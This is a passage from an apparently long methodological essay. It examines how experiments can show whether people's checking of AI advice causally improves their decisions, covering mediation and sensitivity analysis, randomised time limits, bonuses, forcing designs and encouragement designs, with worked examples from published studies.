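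This doesn't show that the extra checking was useless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two groups on the second job runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, which includes a gain of 0.14. Participants also averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

Some of the extra checking was also in the wrong place. On the second job, the warning significantly increased only the time, clicks and page visits on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the dashboard's errors were not visible. On the first job, the only significant increase was in detailed pages. The average time on the profile overviews was much lower with the warning (121 seconds, against 234), but the paper reports no significant difference in time for that job, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

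Warned participants did rate their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. But two of the four statements in this rating were about whether they had considered all the information and accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. People who had just read that checking was essential would probably score higher on these statements even if their choices were no better.

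Kupfer and colleagues conclude from the correlation that verification "influences decision quality". The correlation could also arise if participants who were more interested in the task both opened more pages and judged applicants better.

### How strong a common cause would have to be

Because no one can test the lower line of sequential ignorability with such data, Imai and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis. The product method assumes that ρ, the correlation between the two errors, is zero. In the sensitivity analysis, the researcher recalculates the indirect effect for other values of ρ and reports the value at which the effect disappears. In the example with a false indirect effect, this value is 0.4, which is also the true correlation.

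The value at which the effect disappears is simply the correlation between checking and the outcome that remains after the researcher removes the warning's effects on both. A sensitivity analysis therefore adds no evidence that checking caused the outcome. It tells readers how strong the common causes would have to be to produce the whole correlation, and readers have to judge from other knowledge whether such causes exist. Imai and colleagues express this in terms of variance. For a single common cause:

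ρ² = share of the remaining variance in checking that it explains × share of the remaining variance in the outcome that it explains

To produce a correlation of 0.4, a common cause would have to explain 40% of the remaining variance in each variable, or 20% in one and 80% in the other.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports exam results from 770 high school students in Taipei who took a five-month programming course with an AI tutor. For a random half, an algorithm chose practice problems to suit each student, while the others followed a fixed sequence. The algorithm raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, and the researchers suggest that it did so by increasing effort. This explanation has the same form as the claim about warnings, although the students were not checking AI advice.

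| Mediator | Indirect effect (SD) | Direct effect (SD) | ρ at which the indirect effect disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time on the platform | 0.193 | −0.031 | 0.3 |
| Total number of attempts | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.3 |

These effects come from the supplement and differ slightly from those in the main text. Chung and colleagues describe the result as robust to moderate confounding, and say they don't interpret the estimates as necessarily causal. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they say the analysis suggests that greater engagement drove the gains.

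A trait would have to explain 30% of the remaining variance in both effort and exam scores to produce a correlation of 0.3. That would be a strong trait, because the researchers had already adjusted for school, earlier academic performance, self-rated programming ability and other characteristics. Diligence still seems a plausible candidate, since they measured motivation with a single question about why the student took the course. A weaker trait could also leave an indirect effect too small to distinguish from zero.

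The indirect effects in the two rows add up to more than twice the total effect, so they can't represent separate routes. Students who make more attempts also spend more time, so each estimate probably includes some of the other measure's effect.

The sensitivity analysis also covers only common causes that existed before the treatment, so it does not cover problem difficulty, which the algorithm raised somewhat on average. Harder problems take longer and may also teach more per minute, so difficulty could distort this analysis in the same way that suspicion distorts an analysis of a warning. In a pilot study with 28 students, Chung and colleagues found no significant effect of difficulty on average, but the estimate was very imprecise (0.42 standard deviations per level of difficulty, with a standard error of 0.36). The effect was significantly more positive for students who already knew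 some Python, so harder problems may have raised scores for some students.

In a study of checking, a value of 0.3 would be even less reassuring. In the earlier example, where suspicion alone linked checking to RSR, the correlation between checking and keeping the right answer was 0.29. Suspicion of ordinary strength could therefore fully account for a result like this one.

Knowing the likely direction of a common cause can help rule it out as an explanation. In the Ku Klux Klan experiment, the estimated indirect effect was negative and would disappear only at a ρ of −0.68. The most obvious common cause was political ideology, since conservative students probably cared more about public order and were more tolerant of the rally. This would make ρ positive, so ideology could not explain a negative effect. Similarly, suspicion of the AI makes ρ positive for RSR and negative for RAIR. If a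 warning had a positive indirect effect on RAIR through checking, suspicion of the AI could not explain it, and the true effect might be larger. But people's doubts about their own answers, or differences in skill, could still explain the effect.

### Randomising checking as well as the warning

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that mediation analysis is likely to be biased without experiments that manipulate the mediator, and that some of its problems remain even with them. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) think a single study can rarely explain a psychological process satisfactorily.

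Experiments may not be enough to establish an indirect effect, because people differ in how they respond. Suppose a warning makes half of the participants check for one minute longer, but they skim the source and gain nothing. The other half check every answer by habit, so the warning doesn't change their behavior, but each minute of checking raises their RSR by 20 percentage points. One experiment could correctly show that the warning adds half a minute of checking on average, and another that a minute of checking adds ten points on average. Multiplying these averages gives an indirect effect of five points, but the true indirect effect is zero for every participant.

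Defenders of mediation analysis reply that researchers can improve their study designs as well as report sensitivity analyses. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms*, concede that randomising only the treatment is not enough. When the mediator and outcome each have two values, such as checked or unchecked and right or wrong, the range of indirect effects that fit the data always includes zero. They therefore propose experiments that also change the mediator.

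In their parallel design, the researcher randomly divides participants between two experiments. In one, only the warning is random and people check as they like. In the other, the researcher also decides at random whether each person has to open the source or cannot open it. Suppose that when people check as they like, the warning raises RSR from 45% to 60%, and that the other experiment gives these results:

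| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Source unavailable | 40% | 49% |
| Source compulsory | 60% | 69% |

The warning adds 15 points in total. It adds nine whether or not people open the source, so nine points are its direct effect and the remaining six are its indirect effect through checking. This subtraction works only if the direct effect doesn't depend on whether people check. If the warning added nine points without the source and 19 with it, perhaps because warned people read more carefully, there would be no single direct effect to subtract.

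The table also shows that opening the source raises RSR by 20 points with or without the warning, which the researcher can learn without mediation analysis. The researcher needs the first experiment only to work out how much of the warning's benefit comes from checking.

Both uses of the table require that making people check or preventing them from checking affects their answers only by changing how much they check. Imai and colleagues call this the consistency assumption, and note that it often means keeping participants unaware of the manipulation. This is hard to do when participants are required to open a source. They may take the requirement as a hint that the AI is wrong, or click through the page without reading it. The 20 points would then apply to compulsory checks, and people who open a source because they want to know the answer might gain more or less.

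In a crossover design, each person takes part twice. They first check freely, with or without the warning. The researcher then switches the warning and holds the person's checking at the level they chose the first time. A key assumption, according to Imai's lecture slides *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, is that nothing carries over from the first round. That is unlikely to hold for AI advice, because people can't forget a warning, and someone who has already checked a question may know the answer. Using new questions would avoid only the second problem, and people who caught an error in the first round might still distrust the AI in the next.

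When researchers can't or don't want to control checking completely, they can randomly encourage it. Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, describes a version with six groups, where people with and without the treatment are encouraged, discouraged or neither. A gentle prompt is less likely than a compulsory page to change how people regard the AI's answer. But the results then apply only to people whose checking changes in response to the prompt, and these people may differ from those whose checking changes in response to the warning.

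## Experiments that change time, cost or incentives

Researchers can get people to check more by giving them more time, making the AI's answers easier to verify or paying more for right answers. If they choose at random who gets this encouragement, the groups with and without it will on average start with the same doubts. People will still check the answers they doubt, but prior suspicion can't explain why one group rejects more errors. This holds only if the researchers compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, because people who actually checked may have been more suspicious to begin with than those who didn't.

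Random assignment shows that a change in time, cost or incentives affected people's decisions, but not that it did so through checking. A bonus may lead people to work out their own answer without testing the AI's, and a compulsory delay may annoy people and make them trust the AI less. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much people checked. If people didn't check more, the change must have affected their decisions in some other way.

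These experiments also need separate results for right and wrong AI answers, to show whether people became more discerning and rejected more wrong answers but not more right ones, or just became less trusting and rejected more of both. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and an intervention makes people reject an extra 10% of both its right and its wrong answers. They would reject two more wrong answers but also eight more right ones. If the study measured only responses to wrong answers, the intervention would look successful.

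### Changing the time limit

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people resist an AI's errors better when they have more time. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per trial, in four blocks of nine trials. Everyone saw the same 36 students in the same order, but the researchers randomised the order of the time limits for each person. On eight trials, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants had practised on 15 other students, so they had a good chance of catching these errors.

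Participants rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A linear fit gives an increase of one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the gain over 15 seconds could be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 27. On the other 28 trials, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every time limit.

This looks like better discernment, since less trusting participants would have disagreed more on all the trials. But the AI must also have been wrong on seven of the 28 trials, since it was right on 21 (58.3%) of the 36. If extra time had helped as much with these seven as with the planted errors, disagreement across the 28 trials would have risen by about five points, so it probably helped less with the AI's own mistakes. That would make sense, because the AI made these on students whose records pointed to the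 wrong result, and people who study the same records for longer may well make the same mistakes.

Participants given more time didn't necessarily spend it checking. They couldn't move on until the time had run out, and Rastogi and colleagues judge from the timing of the last clicks that participants kept reasonably well to the limits. But only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available. Participants also had no source to open, so they could use the extra seconds only to think, and some may have made their own prediction without testing the AI's.

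Extra time alone did little to improve accuracy in a larger experiment with 479 people, who saw three facts that the AI lacked. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, while another had about 18 seconds on every trial. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people with 25 seconds answered correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people with 18 seconds. People who had 25 seconds but no AI were right on 61.8% of these trials. People who had the same extra time and also saw that the AI's confidence was low were right 43.8% of the time. But a low-confidence label gives people a reason to suspect the AI, so this gain may have had little to do with the extra time.

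The varying limits may also have changed how much people trusted the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, people with only 10 seconds agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% for people with 18 seconds. If time pressure simply made people accept advice, the people with 10 seconds should have agreed more often. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that participants came to underestimate the AI because they got more time only when it was unsure.

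A time limit can also keep affecting people after it ends. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 159 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, alternating between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working under the timer, people behaved much the same without it. The researchers then gave another 316 people either a timer throughout or none at all. People with a timer over-relied more when the advice came before their own answer than in the other conditions, but the researchers saw no such difference among people without one. Such carry-over may have shrunk the effect of time in the student experiment, where every participant worked under all four limits.

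### A countdown for pathologists

Specialists may react differently from online workers. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The participants did this alone first, then with an AI's estimate at least two weeks later. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a common genetic test.

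Pathologists gave up a right judgment for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The pathologists seemed to rely on the AI more under the countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, reports that the average weight they gave the AI's advice was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017), where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. This average combines good and bad advice, so it can't show whether the countdown made them worse at telling one from the other.

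The measure may also exaggerate the change, because it compares the final estimate with the one made weeks earlier and treats any difference as a response to the AI. The countdown also applied to the earlier estimates and made them less accurate (off by 15.3 points on average, compared with 13.6). A hasty estimate will tend to differ more from the same person's later one even if the AI has no influence.

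The countdown also took away the pathologists' clear view of the cells. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that the tissue image and the AI's output both blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed, though pathologists could still enter an estimate after the ten seconds. In this analysis, the countdown also seemed to weaken their tendency to favor advice close to their own earlier estimate. If so, time pressure made them less reluctant to accept advice that differed from that estimate. The 2024 report on the reversed judgments gives no measure of how long they examined each image, so the countdown's effect on checking remains unknown.

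### A time limit with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. On six of them, participants could choose whether to ask a chatbot, which the researchers randomly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one. In an experiment with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

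People opened the chatbot about as often with the time limit (49.9% of trials) as without it (53.9%). Among those who opened it, the share who followed a right answer fell from 80.3% to 67.4%, while the share who followed a wrong one fell only from 74.6% to 72.3%. The limit appears to have made people less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the two changes did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.10). Some people may also have run out of time before entering the chatbot's right answer, which would make it look as if they had rejected it.

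The time limit hardly changed how often people opened the chatbot. Opening it is only a way to get advice, so the experiment does not show whether people checked what the chatbot told them.

### Making the AI's answer easier to check

Researchers can also make checking easier without changing the time allowed. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting an error. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by following the line.

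The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares (coefficient 1.74, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The size of other coefficients in the paper suggests that this one is on the log-odds scale. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the largest mazes were nearly six times as high without highlighting as with it.

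This fits the idea that people check when checking takes little effort and the alternative is hard. But highlighting also showed people evidence of the error, and they could notice the line crossing a wall without having decided to check anything. In another version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The blue line almost labels the AI's suggestion as wrong, and these people may have needed less effort to reject it than people who saw no route at all. A study that correlated time with outcomes across these versions could easily find that people who spent less time caught more errors.

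The comparison with the blue line was also not randomised. The researchers recruited the blue-line group later and compared it with participants from the earlier studies. They did the same with 170 people who saw the AI's route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighting in both the medium and the large mazes (a coefficient of about 1.63 in each). The extra work of matching words to a maze is a plausible reason, but the two groups could also have differed from the start.

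Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether highlighting saved effort by asking 76 people how much pay they would give up for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, people gave up about 17 more for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. This suggests that people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

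The maze study doesn't show how much people checked. The researchers treat testing the AI's route and solving the maze alone as one strategy, which they call engaging with the task, so overreliance could fall without anyone testing the AI's answer. They also don't give separate results for the AI's correct suggestions. In the largest mazes, though, overall accuracy was higher with highlighting. Four out of five suggestions were correct, so general distrust would probably have lowered accuracy. Highlighting therefore seems to have made people more discerning in those mazes.

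### Paying for right answers

A bonus raises the value of a right answer without making the AI's errors easier to see. In another of the maze studies, 114 people worked on the largest mazes and earned one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. The coefficient was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high when a right answer paid one cent.

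Participants didn't find out during this part of the study whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn from the bonus how often the AI was wrong. This makes the study a fairly clean test of the effect of money. But people could earn the bonus by solving the maze themselves, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't report whether the larger bonus also led people to reject more correct suggestions.

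Shaw and Nave combined a bonus with feedback in an experiment with 450 people, using the same puzzles and chatbot as before. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
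| Right when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed a right answer after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected a wrong answer after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People who received the bonus and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often and followed right answers slightly more often, so lower trust alone doesn't explain the change. Shaw and Nave infer from the answers that participants monitored the chatbot more closely and corrected it when necessary. They don't report a measure of checking.

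Feedback could produce the same pattern without any extra checking. The chatbot was wrong about half of the time, and anyone who followed a wrong answer found out at once, which gave them a reason to suspect the next one. Because the wrong answers were always the tempting ones, people could also learn what kind of answer to suspect and so become more discerning. To separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, a researcher would need two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only the feedback.

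People also became much better at solving the puzzles on their own. Their accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 points, more than their accuracy with it. This alone could account for the higher accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. As a rough check, take accuracy without the chatbot as the share of initial answers that would have been right. Assume also that people who would have been right alone stay right when the chatbot is right, and that people who would have been wrong alone stay wrong when it is wrong. Then:

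Implied RSR = 30.7 ÷ 42.4 = 72% without the bonus and feedback, and 45.5 ÷ 64.2 = 71% with them

Implied RAIR = (68.5 − 42.4) ÷ (100 − 42.4) = 45% without them, and (81.0 − 64.2) ÷ (100 − 64.2) = 47% with them

Neither ratio changes much. These figures are approximate and include trials on which people never opened the chatbot, but they show that people could have gained all this accuracy by reasoning better, without treating the chatbot's answers any differently.

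The results for people who used the chatbot once or never support this reading. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, their accuracy rose from 41.9% to 59.9%, although they rarely saw its answers. Accuracy rose somewhat less among people who used it at least twice, from 26.8% to 40.6%.

The rejection rate may still have doubled because people treated the chatbot's answers differently. But this rate covers only trials on which people chose to open the chatbot, and the bonus and feedback may have changed that choice. For example, if people stopped asking about puzzles they found hopeless, they would have been able to recognise a wrong answer in a larger share of the remaining trials. The accuracy figures don't have this problem because they cover everyone, whether or not they opened the chatbot.

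### Forcing people to think first

People can ignore a bonus, but cognitive forcing adds a step to the decision that interrupts a quick response and makes them think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this for doctors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. In the experiment, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. Some participants had no AI, while others immediately saw an AI's suggestions with an explanation and, in some cases, a note when the AI was unsure.

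The rest used one of three forcing designs. Some saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to make their own decision before seeing it and could then change their mind. People who used these designs accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw suggestions and explanations immediately. They still accepted some wrong suggestions on questions where they would have done better alone.

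None of the three designs makes people check the AI's answer. Someone who never clicks the button to see the AI's suggestion can't follow a wrong one, but hasn't checked it either. During a 30-second wait, people can work out their own answer or do nothing. People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may grow suspicious simply because it disagrees with theirs. All three designs could therefore reduce overreliance without any extra checking.

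The forcing designs may also have made people less trusting. Buçinca and colleagues found that people over-relied less on the AI with designs they trusted less, liked less and found harder to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs also reduced reliance on the AI's correct suggestions. We'd expect this from general distrust, but people could still have become somewhat more discerning if they rejected wrong suggestions more readily than correct ones.

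On average, the forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't. The designs may have given everyone a chance to think that only some people used. This difference means that an average effect could combine a large benefit for some people with almost none for others.

### Randomising after the initial answer

Most of these experiments can't show effects on RAIR or RSR because participants gave no initial answer. Even if participants did give one, a bonus or time limit that applied from the start could change which trials count towards each ratio, as an early warning could.

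Suppose a bonus makes people work harder on their initial answers but doesn't change how they treat advice. They answer 100 questions on which the AI is wrong and 100 equally difficult ones on which it is right. Without the bonus, their initial answers are right on 40 questions in each set. With the bonus, they work out another 20 in each set, but are less sure of those answers than of the first 40.

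When the AI is wrong, people who have the right answer keep it on 80% of the 40 easier questions and 50% of the 20 harder ones. When the AI is right and they are wrong, they adopt its answer on 90% of the 20 harder questions and 60% of the 40 they can't solve even with the bonus.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: initial answer right | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, final answer right | 32 | 42 |
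| RSR | 80% | 70% |
| AI right: initial answer wrong | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, final answer right | 42 | 24 |
| RAIR | 70% | 60% |

The bonus raises the number of right answers from 114 to 126 out of 200, but it also lowers both ratios by ten points, so a researcher might conclude that it made people worse at using advice. The ratios fall because the 20 harder questions in each set now count towards RSR, and people easily give up their own answers to these questions. They no longer count towards RAIR, where people were quick to accept the AI's answers to them. With other numbers, the same shift could raise both ratios.

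Political scientists call this problem post-treatment bias, and Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn about it in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It*. Random assignment makes whole groups comparable, but they may stop being comparable once the researcher keeps only the cases that meet a condition the treatment could have affected. The rejection rates in the chatbot experiment have this weakness because they cover only cases in which participants opened the chatbot.

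The pathology experiment collected initial answers, but the countdown applied to them too. The 19 reversals in each condition are out of all 280 estimates, whereas RSR covers only estimates that started out right and met wrong advice. RSR could therefore have changed even though the number of reversals did not. For example, if 80 estimates qualified without the countdown and 60 with it, RSR would be 76% without the countdown and 68% with it. Even a change in RSR would be hard to interpret, because the countdown could have altered which images qualified.

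A researcher can avoid this by asking for the initial answer before tossing the coin, then showing the advice together with the extra time, bonus or forced step. The coin toss then can't affect whether the initial answer is right. The timing of these changes may also affect how people react to them. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which time pressure could raise or lower reliance on advice, depending partly on when in the decision the pressure began.

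When each person answers several questions, random assignment on one trial can still affect the initial answer on the next. Someone who has just earned a bonus may work harder on the next question, and feedback is bound to carry over. The safest approach is to collect initial answers to all the questions before anyone hears about a bonus, timer or feedback, then assign people to groups and show them the advice. The pathologists already worked in two rounds, so using the countdown only in the second would have been enough.

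This solution doesn't work for the forcing design in which people decide before they see the advice. The initial answer is the treatment, so the comparison group can't have one, which leaves RAIR and RSR undefined there. Researchers instead have to compare the final accuracy of everyone in each group, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

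## Experiments that randomise the chance or encouragement to check

A bonus or a time limit can change how people work out their own answers as well as how much they check. Researchers can target checking more narrowly by randomising whether the AI's answer comes with sources, or whether a message asks people to open them. Statisticians call this an encouragement design, in which each person still decides whether to check. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, counts Zelen's 1979 and 1990 work on such designs among the forerunners of the methods now used to analyse them.

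### From the effect of an offer to the effect of checking

Suppose a researcher offers sources to a random half of participants, who open them on only 25% of trials. RSR is 50% in the group offered sources and 45% in the other group. The five-point difference is the effect of the offer, and the comparison is fair because both groups started with the same doubts on average. But the difference understates the effect of opening a source, because the sources stayed closed on most trials.

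To estimate the effect of opening a source, divide the trials into those on which the person would open a source if they had one and those on which they wouldn't. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix. If unopened sources have no influence, the offer changed nothing on 75% of trials, so the whole gain came from the other 25%. RSR on those trials must have risen by 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 points. In general:

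Effect of checking on those moved to check = effect of the offer on the outcome ÷ effect of the offer on the share who check

In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1993; journal version 1996), Angrist, Imbens and Rubin worked out when this ratio is a causal effect. The offer has to be random, and one person's offer can't affect another person's result. The offer has to make some people check who otherwise wouldn't, without making anyone check less. It also has to affect the outcome only by changing whether people check (the exclusion restriction).

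Even then, the ratio applies only to compliers, the people whose checking depended on the offer. *Bounds on Average Treatment Effects* (2023) points out that extending it to everyone requires strong assumptions, such as that the effect is the same for each person, and that the exclusion restriction is often debatable.

Comparing people who opened a source with everyone else would reintroduce suspicion as a possible cause of any difference between them. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example in which 20 of the 100 people assigned to a treatment don't comply, and those 20 probably differ from the 80 who do.

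The ratio magnifies small violations of the exclusion restriction. If people open sources on 25% of trials, and the mere sight of sources raises accuracy by one point on every trial, the ratio will be four points too high. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) discusses a case in which the encouragement itself, and not only the vaccine, may have affected patients' health.

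### Source links that appear at random

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question and was right on half of them. Half of the answers came with an explanation, and half came with three clickable links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once, and the researchers randomised which question got which combination. They asked participants not to search the web themselves.

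When links were available, participants clicked one on 25.0% of trials where the AI was wrong and 26.6% of trials where it was right. But 189 people never clicked, and 45 clicked on all four of their trials with links. Those 45 people account for 180 of the 318 trials with a click, so any effect of clicking is mostly an effect on habitual checkers.

When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly on 37.0% of trials where they clicked a link and 24.2% of trials where links were present but they didn't click. The 12.8-point gap could come from what they read, earlier suspicion, or differences between clickers and non-clickers.

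Kim and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their participants' ratings. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's justification at 4.58 when they had clicked on the sources and 5.08 when they hadn't. The researchers say that poor justifications may have prompted the clicks, or that reading the sources may have lowered the ratings. Clicking went with ratings 0.79 points lower for wrong answers and 0.25 lower for right ones. Since participants clicked about equally often for wrong and right answers, some of the larger gap for wrong answers probably came from what they found in the sources.

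Because the links were assigned at random, an estimate doesn't have to compare people who clicked with people who didn't. The figures below are calculated from the published averages, pooling answers with and without explanations. Participants gave no initial answers, so accuracy when the AI was wrong stands in for RSR, and accuracy when it was right stands in for RAIR.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
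|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without links | 19.5% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy with links | 27.4% | 76.6% |
| Effect of offering links | 7.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Trials with a click, when links were present | 25.0% | 26.6% |
| Estimated effect of clicking (ratio) | 32 points | 15 points |
| Observed gap between clicked and unclicked trials | 12.8 points | 6.9 points |

If the exclusion restriction holds, clicking helped people reject wrong answers and accept right ones, and both effects were more than twice as large as the observed gaps.

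The estimate for wrong answers implies an oddly low success rate without links, though. If people were right on 37% of the trials where they clicked, and clicking added 32 points, they would have been right on only about 5% of those trials without links. Counting trials gives the same result. With links, people were right on 112 of the 462 trials where they didn't click. Without links, they were right on 120 of 616 trials. If unopened links make no difference, 112 of those 120 successes came from trials where people wouldn't have clicked anyway. That leaves eight successes for the other 154 trials.

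So on trials where people chose to click, they would otherwise have accepted about 95% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 76% on the remaining trials. If suspicion had prompted the clicks, the acceptance rate should have been lower on the trials where people clicked. The same calculation implies that they would have accepted only 67% of right answers on those trials. Participants did find Theta's wrong answers somewhat more convincing than its right ones, but without links the acceptance rates differed by only about eight percentage points overall (80.5% compared with 72.7%).

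Chance may be part of the explanation. The published averages come with no standard error for the ratio. If all the trials were independent, the ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from about 13 to 51 points for wrong answers and from −4 to 33 for right ones, and the implied accuracy of 5% could be as high as about 22%. Clickers may also have been people who knew little about the questions and would have deferred to the AI if they couldn't check. But there are direct reasons to doubt the exclusion restriction.

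### What unopened links can do

Participants said they reacted to whether an answer had links at all. Some found answers with links more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag". Twenty-nine said they gave a different answer from Theta's because Theta offered no sources. These participants reacted directly to whether links were offered, which the exclusion restriction assumes does not happen.

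Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that the benefit of sources in this experiment may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content, since people clicked so rarely. This could explain the result for right answers. If links made people more willing to accept whatever Theta told them, accuracy would rise even if nobody clicked, and the true effect of clicking could be well below 15 points.

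But credibility can't explain why people accepted fewer wrong answers, since it should have made them accept more. If links did make wrong answers more convincing, clicking must have raised accuracy by more than 32 points to offset that. It can't have raised accuracy by more than 37 points, because accuracy on the clicked trials was only 37%. If the averages are taken at face value, unopened links lowered accuracy by at most about 1.3 points.

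The 32-point estimate would be too high only if unopened links helped people reject wrong answers. The links might have reminded people that the answer could be checked, and so made them think harder. If this raised accuracy by 4.7 points on every trial with links, the estimated effect of clicking would fall to 12.8 points, the same as the observed gap. The averages cannot show whether this happened.

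The individual data could provide a better test, because each participant saw two wrong answers with links and two without. If the exclusion restriction holds, links should make no difference to accuracy for the 189 people who never clicked. The test would be imperfect because some of these people might have clicked if links had appeared on a different question, so their trials without links could include a few on which they were unusually suspicious. Stan's *Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance*, a tutorial for statistical software, takes another approach. It estimates the effect with and without the exclusion restriction to see how much it changes.

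Other experiments confirm that people respond to sources they don't open. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted its answers. The researchers randomly varied whether answers came with no citations, one or five, and took some of the citations from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they came from someone else's question, though valid ones raised it more. People checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%).

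People trusted the answers they checked less than the others, so most of the increase in trust must have come from seeing citations. The exclusion restriction therefore clearly fails here, and dividing the increase by 0.098 would wrongly imply that each check raised trust by about ten times as much as the citations did on average.

Ding and colleagues interpret the lower trust in checked answers as a sign that distrust leads people to check. They also found that people who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in trust. If checking itself greatly reduced trust, the group with five citations should have trusted the answers slightly less. However, so few people checked that the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

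The effect of merely seeing references also varies by topic and person. In Li and Aral's search experiment, references significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about vaccines, gun control or four other topics. The increase was larger among less educated people. Researchers therefore can't estimate this effect in one experiment and subtract it from the results of another.

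### Encouraging people to search for news

Experiments on news come closer to randomising checking alone, because they ask some people to search for information that everyone can look up. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which US participants judged recent news articles that professional fact-checkers also rated. They showed that checking can make judgments worse, though the studies concerned news rather than AI advice.

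Only studies 1 and 5 compared randomly assigned groups. In the other three, people judged an article, were encouraged to search online, and judged it again.

| Study | Comparison | People who judged false articles | Change in share rating false articles true | Change in share rating true articles true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random groups | 1,748 | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Before and after | 1,010 | +7.1 points | +2.1 points* |
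| 3 | Before and after, 3 to 6 months after publication | 982 | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
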